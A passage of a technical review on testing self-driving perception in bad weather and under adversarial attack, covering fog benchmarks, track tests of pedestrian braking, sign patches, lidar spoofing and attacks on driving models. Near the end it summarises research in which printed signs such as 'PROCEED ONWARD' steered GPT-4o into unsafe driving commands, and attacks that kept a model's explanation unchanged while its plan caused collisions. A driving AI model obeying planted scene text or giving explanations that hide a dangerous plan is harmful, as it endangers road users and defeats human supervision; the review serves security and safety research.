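Every detector lost at least 40 points. PV-RCNN, the best in simulated fog, came second to last in real fog. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.39, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. With only seven detectors, chance could easily produce a value that high. Without PV-RCNN, however, the correlation rises to 0.89, so the simulation ranked the other six detectors fairly well.

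The drop in scores is harder to interpret. DENSE was recorded on different roads with a different vehicle, and He and colleagues don't report how the detectors score on its clear-weather recordings, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with fog. The real fog may also have been denser than the average over KITTI-C's five severities. But the real-fog test required an overlap of only 0.5 between the detected and true boxes, while KITTI usually requires 0.7 for cars. The stricter threshold would have produced even lower scores.

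Artificial fog that looks convincing to people may not affect a detector as real fog does, since a realistic-looking fog model has misled a steering network. A fair comparison would use the same car on the same road, first in clear air and then in fog of measured visibility. Testers would add artificial fog of the same visibility to the clear recording and check whether the detector misses the same objects at the same distances as in the real fog.

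## Real weather: recorded data, fog chambers and test tracks

Outdoors, testers need a lot of luck to get the same car, the same road and fog of known visibility together, so they usually give up one of the three. If they record ordinary driving, the weather is real, but they can't choose it and often don't have measurements of it. In a fog chamber or under a row of sprinklers, they can set the density of the fog or rain, but they have little room and can stage few scenes. On a test track, they can drive a whole car at a dummy, which tests everything from the lens to the brakes, but most published tests include only a handful of runs per condition.

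### Recordings of bad weather

Most studies of real weather draw on a few public data sets that are several years old:

| Data set | Recorded in | Size | Record of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENSE, or Seeing Through Fog | Northern Europe | about 12,000 samples, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber | Visibility of 20–100 m for the fog |
| ACDC | Switzerland | about 4,000 images | Only "fog", "rain", "snow" or "night" |
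| K-Radar | South Korea | about 35,000 frames | Weather type; only snow has two levels |
| CADC | Ontario, Canada | about 7,000 frames | Snowfall, graded by how many lidar points a filter removes |

The worst conditions are scarce in all of them. The DENSE team drove more than 10,000 kilometres, but the real-fog test by He and colleagues uses only 442 samples from those drives.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American data set, and tested them on ACDC without further training. Compared with their performance on clear American days, the detectors lost 50–63% of their mAP at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 0–3% in fog.

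The small loss of mAP in fog is misleading, because mAP gives every class the same weight and the fog images contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses. YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors in clear weather, happened to score higher on those 23 buses than on buses in clear weather, which cancelled its losses on pedestrians. The night figure overstates the loss, because it depends heavily on 57 buses and 22 trucks that the detectors mostly failed to find. YOLO11m's loss at night is 54% over all four classes, but only 27% for cars and pedestrians alone.

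The share of labelled pedestrians that the detectors found is more useful:

| Condition | Labelled pedestrians | YOLO11m | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (BDD100K) | 4,242 | 55% | 59% |
| Snow | 778 | 47% | 56% |
| Fog | 238 | 45% | 53% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 42% | 48% |
| Night | 829 | 36% | 39% |

YOLO11m missed noticeably more pedestrians in fog, although its overall score didn't fall. Night was still the worst condition for both detectors.

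Some of these losses may come from the move to Swiss roads and a different camera. ACDC includes a clear-weather photograph of roughly the same view for every bad-weather image, and a baseline from those photographs would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the new roads and camera. The DENSE results from He and colleagues also lack a clear-weather baseline of this kind.

### Where radar holds up

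K-Radar makes it possible to compare sensors in the same scenes. Its radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained several detectors on normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them in all seven of K-Radar's conditions. These are the average precision scores for cars seen from above, for a detector that uses only radar and one that also uses lidar:

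| Weather | RTNH (radar) | L4DR (lidar and radar) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 35.6 | 68.3 |
| Overcast | 65.0 | 80.4 |
| Rain | 38.5 | 68.2 |
| Sleet | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Fog | 72.4 | 81.3 |
| Light snow | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Heavy snow | 31.6 | 31.7 |

Both detectors scored higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog can't help a lidar, so the foggy recordings probably show easier traffic, and we can learn little about the effect of weather by comparing rows. Comparing the two columns within a row is more reliable, because both detectors processed the same scenes. Adding lidar almost doubles the score in normal weather but doesn't improve it in heavy snow.

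Radar holds up less well in bad weather when the test also requires the right height. RTNH's score then falls from 21.7 in normal weather to 11.1 in heavy snow and 10.4 in fog. These scores are noisy, though, and another radar-only detector's score rose from 11.5 to 19.2 in heavy snow. Li and colleagues also scored only cars, which reflect radar waves far better than people do, so the table doesn't show that radar would find a pedestrian in a snowstorm.

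The most worrying result is that training on light snow did not help L4DR in heavy snow. The version trained on normal weather and light snow scored 30.6 in heavy snow, while the version trained without snow scored 31.7. A developer who reports that the training data "includes snow" may therefore have done nothing to improve performance in heavy snow.

K-Radar has no severity levels for fog, so Li and colleagues added artificial fog to clear recordings. A version of L4DR trained on light artificial fog scored 35 in heavy artificial fog, while the earlier version scored 81 in K-Radar's real fog. On DENSE, by contrast, real fog was much harder than artificial fog. These results don't contradict each other, because the labels "fog" and "heavy" don't specify the visibility distance.

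### Who decides that a pedestrian is there?

All of these scores depend on labels, and in fog the annotators may see no better than the camera. Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians and the annotators can make out 60. A detector that finds 54 of those 60 gets a recall of 90%, but it has found only 54% of the pedestrians. If it also detects five of the other 40 from a faint outline, the test counts them as false positives. As the fog thickens, annotators leave more of the hardest cases unlabelled and out of the test, so measured recall can stay level while true recall falls. This may be another reason why fog looks so mild in the ACDC results.

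ACDC's annotators used the clear-weather photographs and the video around each image to identify what they couldn't make out in the image itself. The clear-weather photographs help with kerbs, signs and buildings, but not with pedestrians, who won't be in the same place on the clear day.

Annotators can also draw boxes in the lidar scan and copy them to the camera image. This works well at night, but in dense fog or heavy snow the lidar loses distant objects too. If a radar then detects a car that the lidar missed, that correct detection counts as a false positive. Copied boxes can also be misplaced if the lidar and camera record at slightly different times. In 0.05 seconds, a car crossing at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres.

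A third option is for annotators to work backwards through the recording. A pedestrian visible at 15 metres must have been nearby two seconds earlier, when the fog still hid him. But the annotator has to guess how he moved, and anyone the car never came close to stays unlabelled.

Testers can place an object themselves and measure its position, so they know where it is even if no one can see it. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, used satellite positioning on both the test car and its target to measure the distance between them to within 2 centimetres. They still needed a rule for deciding which detections belonged to the target. When the target is 100 metres away, their rule accepts any detection within 15 metres of it, so the detection rate counts a badly misplaced detection as a success, although the position error does include the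 misplacement.

### Fog chambers and artificial rain

Operators of a fog chamber can control the visibility and easily place targets at surveyed positions. But a typical chamber is only about 30 metres long, and a driving system may need to detect a pedestrian 80 metres away.

Testers can match the contrast at a longer distance by making the fog denser. A pedestrian 30 metres away in fog with a visibility of 37.5 metres keeps 9% of the contrast, the same as one 80 metres away in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. But the pedestrian at 30 metres appears 2.7 times as tall in the image and covers about seven times as many pixels. A detector that passes in the chamber may therefore still fail on the road at the same contrast. A failure in the chamber is more informative, since the real case is probably harder. Chamber walls also reflect light and laser pulses in ways that an open road doesn't.

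Outdoor rain installations have more room. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) used the Virginia Smart Roads, a test facility with sprinklers along more than 200 metres of track. Its 1,231 images show a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres on a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night under street lights. The artificial rain fell at 64 millimetres per hour, which is a cloudburst.

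None of the images show a clear night, so researchers can use them to measure the effect of rain by day and of darkness in rain, but not how much rain worsens detection at night. Because the images cover only one rain rate, they also can't be used to find the rate at which a detector starts to fail.

Trained researchers drew the boxes by hand. They knew both targets were on the track, so they had little reason to leave one out, but the edges of the boxes are less certain. Through a lens with a 60-degree field of view, a dummy 250 metres away is about 12 pixels tall and 3 or 4 wide. If the label is two pixels too far left, a perfectly placed detection has an overlap with it of only about 0.33, below the usual minimum of 0.5.

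Rain in the air and water on the lens are separate problems, but a recording made in rain mixes them. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a way to separate them. A research car from Linz, Austria, records pedestrians with and without a system that blows air at its sensors to clear water off them. The researchers count a test as successful if the detector finds the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, and also calculate the share of frames with a correct detection over ten seconds. Neither measure gives the longest gap in detection, which would be worth adding.

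### One camera and one radar on the track

Perez and colleagues, from the Spanish test company IDIADA and Euro NCAP, used their surveyed targets to find out which variations in Euro NCAP's 2026 tests make perception harder. They fitted a saloon car with a camera and a long-range radar of the kind used in production cars, and had a robot drive it towards car-shaped targets.

Darkness had by far the largest effect. At night the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in estimating the target's distance and speed. The radar's performance hardly changed. Its clearest weakness was a larger error in the target's sideways position when the target car stood at an angle to the road. In most runs with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected the target early enough to be useful. This was due more to where the sensors pointed than to their quality, since the radar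 sat in the front grille and the camera had a narrow field of view.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning the control software, without more accurate sensors. This seems optimistic for darkness, given how badly the camera did, although combining it with radar should help with cars. The conclusion also doesn't extend to weather, because the tests included no rain or fog and they expect weather to have a significant effect. Euro NCAP mostly assesses rain and fog with data from public roads.

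They also left out changes in the target's appearance, for a reason that affects every track test. Manufacturers train their networks on real people and vehicles, but a standard dummy is only designed to resemble a person to the sensors. If testers change the dummy's clothes and the car stops recognising it, the cause may be the clothes alone or the combination of clothes and dummy.

### Whole cars in rain

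The American Automobile Association tested four 2020 crossovers in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). The cars approached a stationary dummy vehicle while a nozzle sprayed water on the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain (Butcher, 2021, *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions*). According to Euronews (2021), no car hit the target in ideal conditions.

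| Test | Ideal conditions | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at 40 km/h | 0% | 17% |
| Collisions at 56 km/h | 0% | 33% |
| Runs in which the car crossed a lane marking | 37% | 69% |

The road stayed dry, as Euronews also notes, so the test mainly covered water on the glass in front of the camera. There was no rain between the car and the target, no spray and no loss of grip, so the same cars could well do worse in a real downpour. A windscreen dirtied with imitation insects and mud caused no collisions at either speed. These cars are now six years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

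### Pedestrians at night

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports track tests of how a pedestrian's clothing affects braking. Kidd and Spivey tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. There was either no street lighting, 10 lux, or 20 lux, the level recommended for American crossings. The dummy crossed in both directions, which gave 24 combinations on low beams. Two more used high beams and black clothes.

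| Car | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

Reflective strips on the joints help drivers recognise a walking pedestrian, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy wearing them, in any lighting. The Subaru's only collision was also in a run with the strips. The Honda never braked for the dummy in a reflective jacket either, although it did brake under street lights when the dummy wore plain black. The Mazda slowed by 30% for the dummy in black without street lighting and by 84% at 20 lux, but lighting made little difference when the dummy wore white.

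The car, dummy, crossing and lighting stayed the same while the clothes changed, so the scene can't explain the failure. Nor can an unrealistic simulation, because the test was physical. Kidd and Spivey don't know the cause, but they suggest that the networks may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls it untenable that clothes people wear for safety may hide them from these systems.

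The two cars that failed, the Honda and the Mazda, both have radar, while the Subaru relies on a pair of cameras. Radar helps little in the dark if the car needs its camera to confirm that an echo comes from a person.

Road workers don't usually wear strips on black. They wear them on bright fluorescent fabric, which might restore the outline. The tests in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) used such an outfit, with four newer cars and five runs per condition. The dummy crossed at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, at night with low beams and no street lighting. The warning distances in this table are for ordinary clothes:

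| Car | Warning distance by day | Warning distance at night | Avoided at night, ordinary clothes | Avoided at night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 17–18 m | 7–11 m; none in 2 runs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 17–20 m | 9–15 m; none in 1 run | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 20–23 m | 21–24 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 24–27 m | 24–28 m | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

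Earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs in 2019, and none of them gave a warning. The new versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, so the technology has improved. Darkness still cut the Honda's warning distance roughly in half, but it didn't reduce the Toyota's.

The four cars together avoided 13 dummies in high-visibility clothing and 12 in ordinary clothes, but individual cars differed. One did better with high-visibility clothing, while the Honda stopped responding, braking in three of five runs for ordinary clothes and in none for high-visibility clothing. This is weak evidence on its own, because if clothing had no effect, all three responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in 12. However, the CR-V's failure to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS tests makes chance a much less likely explanation.

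A count of avoided collisions also does not show how close some of them were. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Toyota stopped 1.4 to 2.1 metres away. The Tesla stopped 26 to 46 centimetres away in its four successful runs, on dry asphalt, and a slightly wet road would probably have led to contact. By day, the Tesla's emergency brake never engaged for the dummy in ordinary clothes, so a driver who missed the warning would have hit it in all five runs. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, and regenerative braking was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 km/h.

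The Toyota avoided the dummy in all ten night runs, the best result in the test, but ten runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as about one in four. All ten runs used the same adult dummy, crossing at the same speed on a dry road.

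## Attack experiments: errors caused on purpose

In the IIHS tests, two of the three cars never slowed for the dummy wearing reflective strips, which nobody had designed to hide a pedestrian. Attackers deliberately look for patterns that cause such errors. Researchers have built adversarial inputs for traffic signs, pedestrians and lidars, and most recently for networks that drive the whole car. Many of these attacks work very well on a network in a laboratory, but far fewer have worked on a car.

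### Why a small designed change has a large effect

Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its error on labelled examples is small. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image until the error is large:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the network, x the original image, y the correct answer and δ the change to the image. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. ε is the largest change allowed to any one value in the image, perhaps 1% of the brightness range. A program works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, moves every value slightly in that direction, and repeats.

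A small change to an image affects the loss by roughly the sum of the effects of changing each pixel value, and a one-megapixel colour image has three million values. Random noise moves about half of them in the direction that increases the loss and half in the direction that reduces it, so most of the effects cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of values. An attack changes every value in the direction that increases the loss, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of values. If all values matter equally, an attack is about √3,000,000, or 1,700, times as effective as random noise of the same strength, and even noise fifty times stronger would have only 3% of the attack's effect.

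Real networks aren't linear, so this ratio is only a guide. Weather isn't random noise either. Fog fades all the pixels together, and the calculation can't predict how much harm that does.

### From pixels to the street

In a digital attack, someone changes the image after the camera has recorded it. This requires access to the car's software. A person with that access could probably interfere with the steering directly, so digital attacks are mainly useful for measuring how fragile a network is.

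A physical attacker controls only a small part of the scene and can't know the exact distance, angle or lighting. The program therefore searches for one pattern that works on average over many simulated views. Most physical attacks use patterns printed on signs, clothes or vehicles. Specially shaped objects can mislead lidar as well as cameras. Other attacks use light. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use lasers, shadows, or flickering light, which leaves stripes in images from cameras that record line by line.

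A convincing experiment also tests a harmless pattern, since any sheet of paper hides part of what is behind it. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian stood in front of a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but did not find them at all when they wore the printed attack pattern on their chest. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses grey, white and random-noise patches as controls.

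Attacks are usually weaker in the physical world than in simulation. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66–73% of the time, less often than in simulation, and the study attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. An attack that fools the detector can also fail to affect the whole driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

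### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that show recognised signs to the driver. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car at 5 mph across the roof of a car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign with a printed pattern on it. They made the patterns using three earlier attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which are all designed to stop a system from detecting the sign. Car makers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues designed each pattern against one of two public networks and tested whether it also worked on the cars.

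Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two public networks gave 30 combinations, each with three runs. The attack succeeded in every run of two combinations, both times hiding the stop sign from the same car, and failed in every run of the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original publications had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred their patterns between laboratory networks.

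Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Laboratory studies usually count the frames in which the detector misses the sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, and a car that detects a sign only briefly can still display it at that point. They showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there.

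With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while one that creates a fake sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m chances to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the formula to printed stop signs that they photographed outdoors at up to 30 metres. Here the attacker knows the network completely:

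| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated chance of hiding it from a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The fake-sign version of SIB had an estimated success rate of 87.6%. An older experiment with real driver assistance systems suggests such attacks are practical. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a billboard advertisement for about half a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot reacted to it.

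But memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car fooled has memory. The patterns may not have worked on the car makers' networks. The formula also multiplies the probabilities as if each stretch of road were independent, although the same pattern stays on the sign throughout. If the pattern works at one distance because of a general weakness in the network, it will probably work at others too, and the true chance of hiding the sign is then higher than the formula gives.

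The low speed also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but about three seconds at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues' formula implies that hiding a sign should be much easier at normal speed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

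Sign memory should also help in bad weather, because a car that detects a stop sign between two bursts of spray can still warn the driver. Memory can't protect pedestrians in the same way, because they move.

### A pedestrian hidden from a lidar

An attack on a lidar sends laser pulses at the sensor, either to create points where there is nothing or to drown out the echoes from a real object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replayed laser signals put false points into the sensor's data but produced no false obstacle in the driving software Baidu Apollo, because the points were too few and covered too narrow an angle to resemble a car. Later attack devices were stronger, and Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that tests of nine commercial lidars found weaknesses in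 both older and newer models. But the target in such experiments stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks at realistic speeds. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a closed, straight, flat road at 10 to 60 km/h. A device beside the road tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and aimed laser pulses at it. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the device and, for safety, 2 metres outside the lane. The researchers made four runs at each speed and checked whether a detector could find the pedestrian in the lidar data.

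They used two attacks. The older one floods the lidar with pulses, and they tried it on the Livox Horizon. The newer one is for lidars with pulse fingerprinting, a feature that accepts an echo only if the timing of its pulses matches what the lidar sent out, and they tried it on the Hesai AT128. The table compares the attacks' success at 60 km/h with the share of detections that failed without any attack:

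| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox: missed without attack | Livox: attack success | Hesai: missed without attack | Hesai: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

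Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the car needs about 33 metres to stop. In the Livox test, the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was well within that distance.

The Hesai result is clear only beyond 30 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so a 50% "success rate" there shows no effect. In the last 10 metres, it missed him less often under attack than without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker performance at short range mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal, but the detector's poor performance without the attack matters just as much.

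A separate experiment tested the consequences. A small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under attack, the vehicle hit the car. A false wall made the same vehicle stop for as long as the attack lasted. The crash speed was limited to 5 km/h to protect the test site, so no experiment combined realistic speed with automated driving. The vehicle also had an older lidar and detected obstacles with a simple method that groups nearby points.

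If a car has other sensors besides lidar, whether the attack causes a crash depends on how the car combines the sensor data. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces attacks from the sensor to the collision, lists several conditions for a crash, including that lidar dominates the combined result and that the attack continues without long gaps while the car is close to the target. Before publication, Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and they note that such vehicles may have countermeasures.

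### End-to-end and vision-language driving

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering command without first listing the objects around the vehicle. An attacker can therefore try to change the path directly. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers showed patterns on a phone screen to a small physical vehicle that was always instructed to go straight. One pattern turned the steering by an average of 20.5° to the left, another by 13.1° to the right, and a third brought it back almost to the centre. An attacker could choose the vehicle's route by switching between the patterns.

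Some end-to-end planners are harder to mislead with a patch than others. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that digital changes seriously degraded several planners, but a single patch meant to work in many scenes had less effect. For one planner, GTRS-Dense, the patch raised the collision measure to 3.7% at most. On a sample drive, patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

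Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can also follow written instructions in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording, colour and position of misleading signs. They tested them on DriveLM, a method that asks a model a series of questions about street images before it chooses an action. On images not used in the optimisation, the signs made OpenAI's GPT-4o give the attacker's answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. For the open model InternVL, the rates were 51% with a sign and 33% without.

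They also printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car that had another robot standing in its way. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, in 88% with a sign on the obstacle, and in 93% with a sign beside it. In one answer it warned of a collision and then told the car to proceed, because a sign on the obstacle read "PROCEED ONWARD". Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

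Developers can't solve this by making a model ignore all text, because it needs to follow real road signs. In an edited street scene in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model followed a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT". In another, it drove on despite a real "Road Closed" sign. The study's defence, which checks whether a sign is relevant to the task, handled both scenes, but each is a single example.

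Some driving models explain their plans in words, which could help a supervisor catch mistakes. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the explanation can stay the same while the plan becomes dangerous. With full access to the driving model Alpamayo, they searched for small image changes that altered the planned path but kept the text. In 81 of 154 recorded scenes (52.6%), the planned path led to a new collision while the explanation, such as stopping to keep a distance from the car ahead, stayed exactly the same. An attack that ignored the text achieved both in only 4.5% of scenes, because it usually changed the explanation too.

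The attack works because the model calculates the text and the path from mostly different parts of the same internal state. The direction in which a small change to this state moves the path most overlaps by only about 2% with the directions that affect the text.

An attack that changed only a patch of road in front of the car still succeeded in 35.1% of scenes. Each scene had its own digital patch, so nobody has shown that a printed one would work. The test also compared the plans with recorded traffic, and the car never drove them. Many of the plans must have been extreme, because the full-image attack moved the planned positions by 53 metres on average over 6.4 seconds. An extra acceleration of about 8 m/s² for the whole period would have a similar effect, and that is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the planned action directly, and even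 a simple limit on acceleration might reject some of these plans.

### Attacks in rain, glare and darkness

Wang and colleagues tested only in bright sunshine, so their results can't show whether rain would make the signs easier or harder to hide. Poor visibility could weaken an attack by blurring the pattern, or strengthen it because the detector is already less certain about the object.

*AdvSerial* (2026) found the second effect. It tested patterns against pedestrian detectors for roadside cameras in five conditions, at distances of 8 to 12 metres. The attack worked best on clear nights and in fog with rain, succeeding 79% of the time in both. Some of those pedestrians might have gone undetected without the attack, so the result needs the same comparison as the Hesai figures. Burbano and colleagues applied an artificial rain filter to their signs, but only for two drone tasks. Success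 rates ranged from 63% to 80%. Across the four combinations of task and model, the rate rose in two, fell in one and barely changed in the other.

Fog may favour an attacker targeting lidar, because the attacking pulse crosses the fog only once, while the lidar's own pulse must travel out and back. At a distance of 50 metres, in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, 5% of the attacking pulse gets through, compared with 0.25% of a real echo, a 20 to 1 relative advantage for the attacker. Sato and colleagues didn't test this, and fog would also make the lidar harder to track.

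Natural light can have effects similar to those of an attack. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues chose the shape and position of a shadow on a traffic sign to make a network misread the sign. They succeeded on 98% of the signs in one data set and 90% in another. A tree or a lamp post could cast the same shadow. But the researchers searched for the worst shadow, so the success rates don't measure how common harmful shadows are. A tester could find out by calculating the shadows that real objects cast over a year and counting how many cause an error.

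Brightness changes and flashing lights can cause errors without any search for a worst-case input. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), sign classifiers got about 50% of signs right after a shift from dark to bright images, and training on simulated brightness changes raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. *PaniCar* (2025), by Feldman, Shams and colleagues, found that an emergency vehicle's flashing lights can make a detector's confidence in that vehicle rise and fall, sometimes below the detection threshold.

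### Do attacks belong in the test envelope?

Some researchers argue that attacks estimate a network's worst case, and that any weakness they expose may also cause errors under natural conditions. There is mathematical support for this. Suppose random noise of strength σ causes an error in 1% of images, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat. The nearest error is then only 2.3σ away from the original image, while a typical noisy version of an image with 150,000 values is about 390σ away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found that image classifiers roughly follow this relationship (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). An attack that succeeds with a very small change is therefore evidence that the network will also make mistakes in random noise.

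In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made classifiers better at handling noise and many kinds of blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. In an experiment with small photographs, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy without any attack fell from 95% to 87%. Making a car's network resistant to attacks could therefore make it less safe on ordinary roads, especially in fog.

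The opposing view is that attacks are a security matter, because how often they happen depends on what people choose to do. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, manufacturers identify threats, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide what to do about the risk. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. A sticker on a sign is cheap and needs no access to the car, though Wang and colleagues' results make its success doubtful. Sato and colleagues' device is expensive and needs specialists, but works much more reliably. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing such risks before their vehicles can be approved, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

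The safety standards are compatible with both views. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should specify robustness and support it with evidence, but protection against attackers falls under cybersecurity engineering. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case that takes security into account and refers to other standards for the details. Neither sets a maximum success rate for attacks.

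Attack experiments can be usefully divided by whether the same input could occur without an attacker. Shadows, flashing lights, damaged signs and reflective clothing also occur in ordinary traffic, so they are triggering conditions and belong in the test envelope, whoever discovered them. An optimised sticker or a laser aimed at a lidar requires an attacker, so its risk depends on the resources and access required for the attack. Digital attacks remain useful for comparing networks during development, but their success rates are a poor guide to the chance of a crash.

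### Defences and failed attacks

A defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to 13 published defences and got around all of them. An example from driving is pulse fingerprinting, a lidar defence. The older lidar attack removed at most about 20% of the points from the two better-protected lidars that Sato and colleagues tested, while the adapted version removed 96% from one and 100% from the other. Fingerprinting still made the attack harder, because the adapted version needs to know the lidar's scan timing. The adapted attack was also weaker over wider angles. On one lidar, the share of points it removed fell from 96% over 20° to 38% over 60°.

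Adversarial training has held up better under adapted attacks, but only partly. A network that Madry and colleagues trained this way still classified 46% of images correctly when they attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 3%. Mathematical proofs can sometimes rule out a successful attack with changes this small.

Many recent defences have not been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a sign classifier on shadows, light patterns and printed patches that its researchers had prepared against fixed networks and then left unchanged. These attacks were not used in training, so they are a fair test of generalisation, but an attacker could design new ones against the classifier. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that cleaning up text inputs greatly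 reduces attacks that corrupt them, but acknowledges that this doesn't address adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues also didn't test sign memory against patterns optimised to work at every distance.

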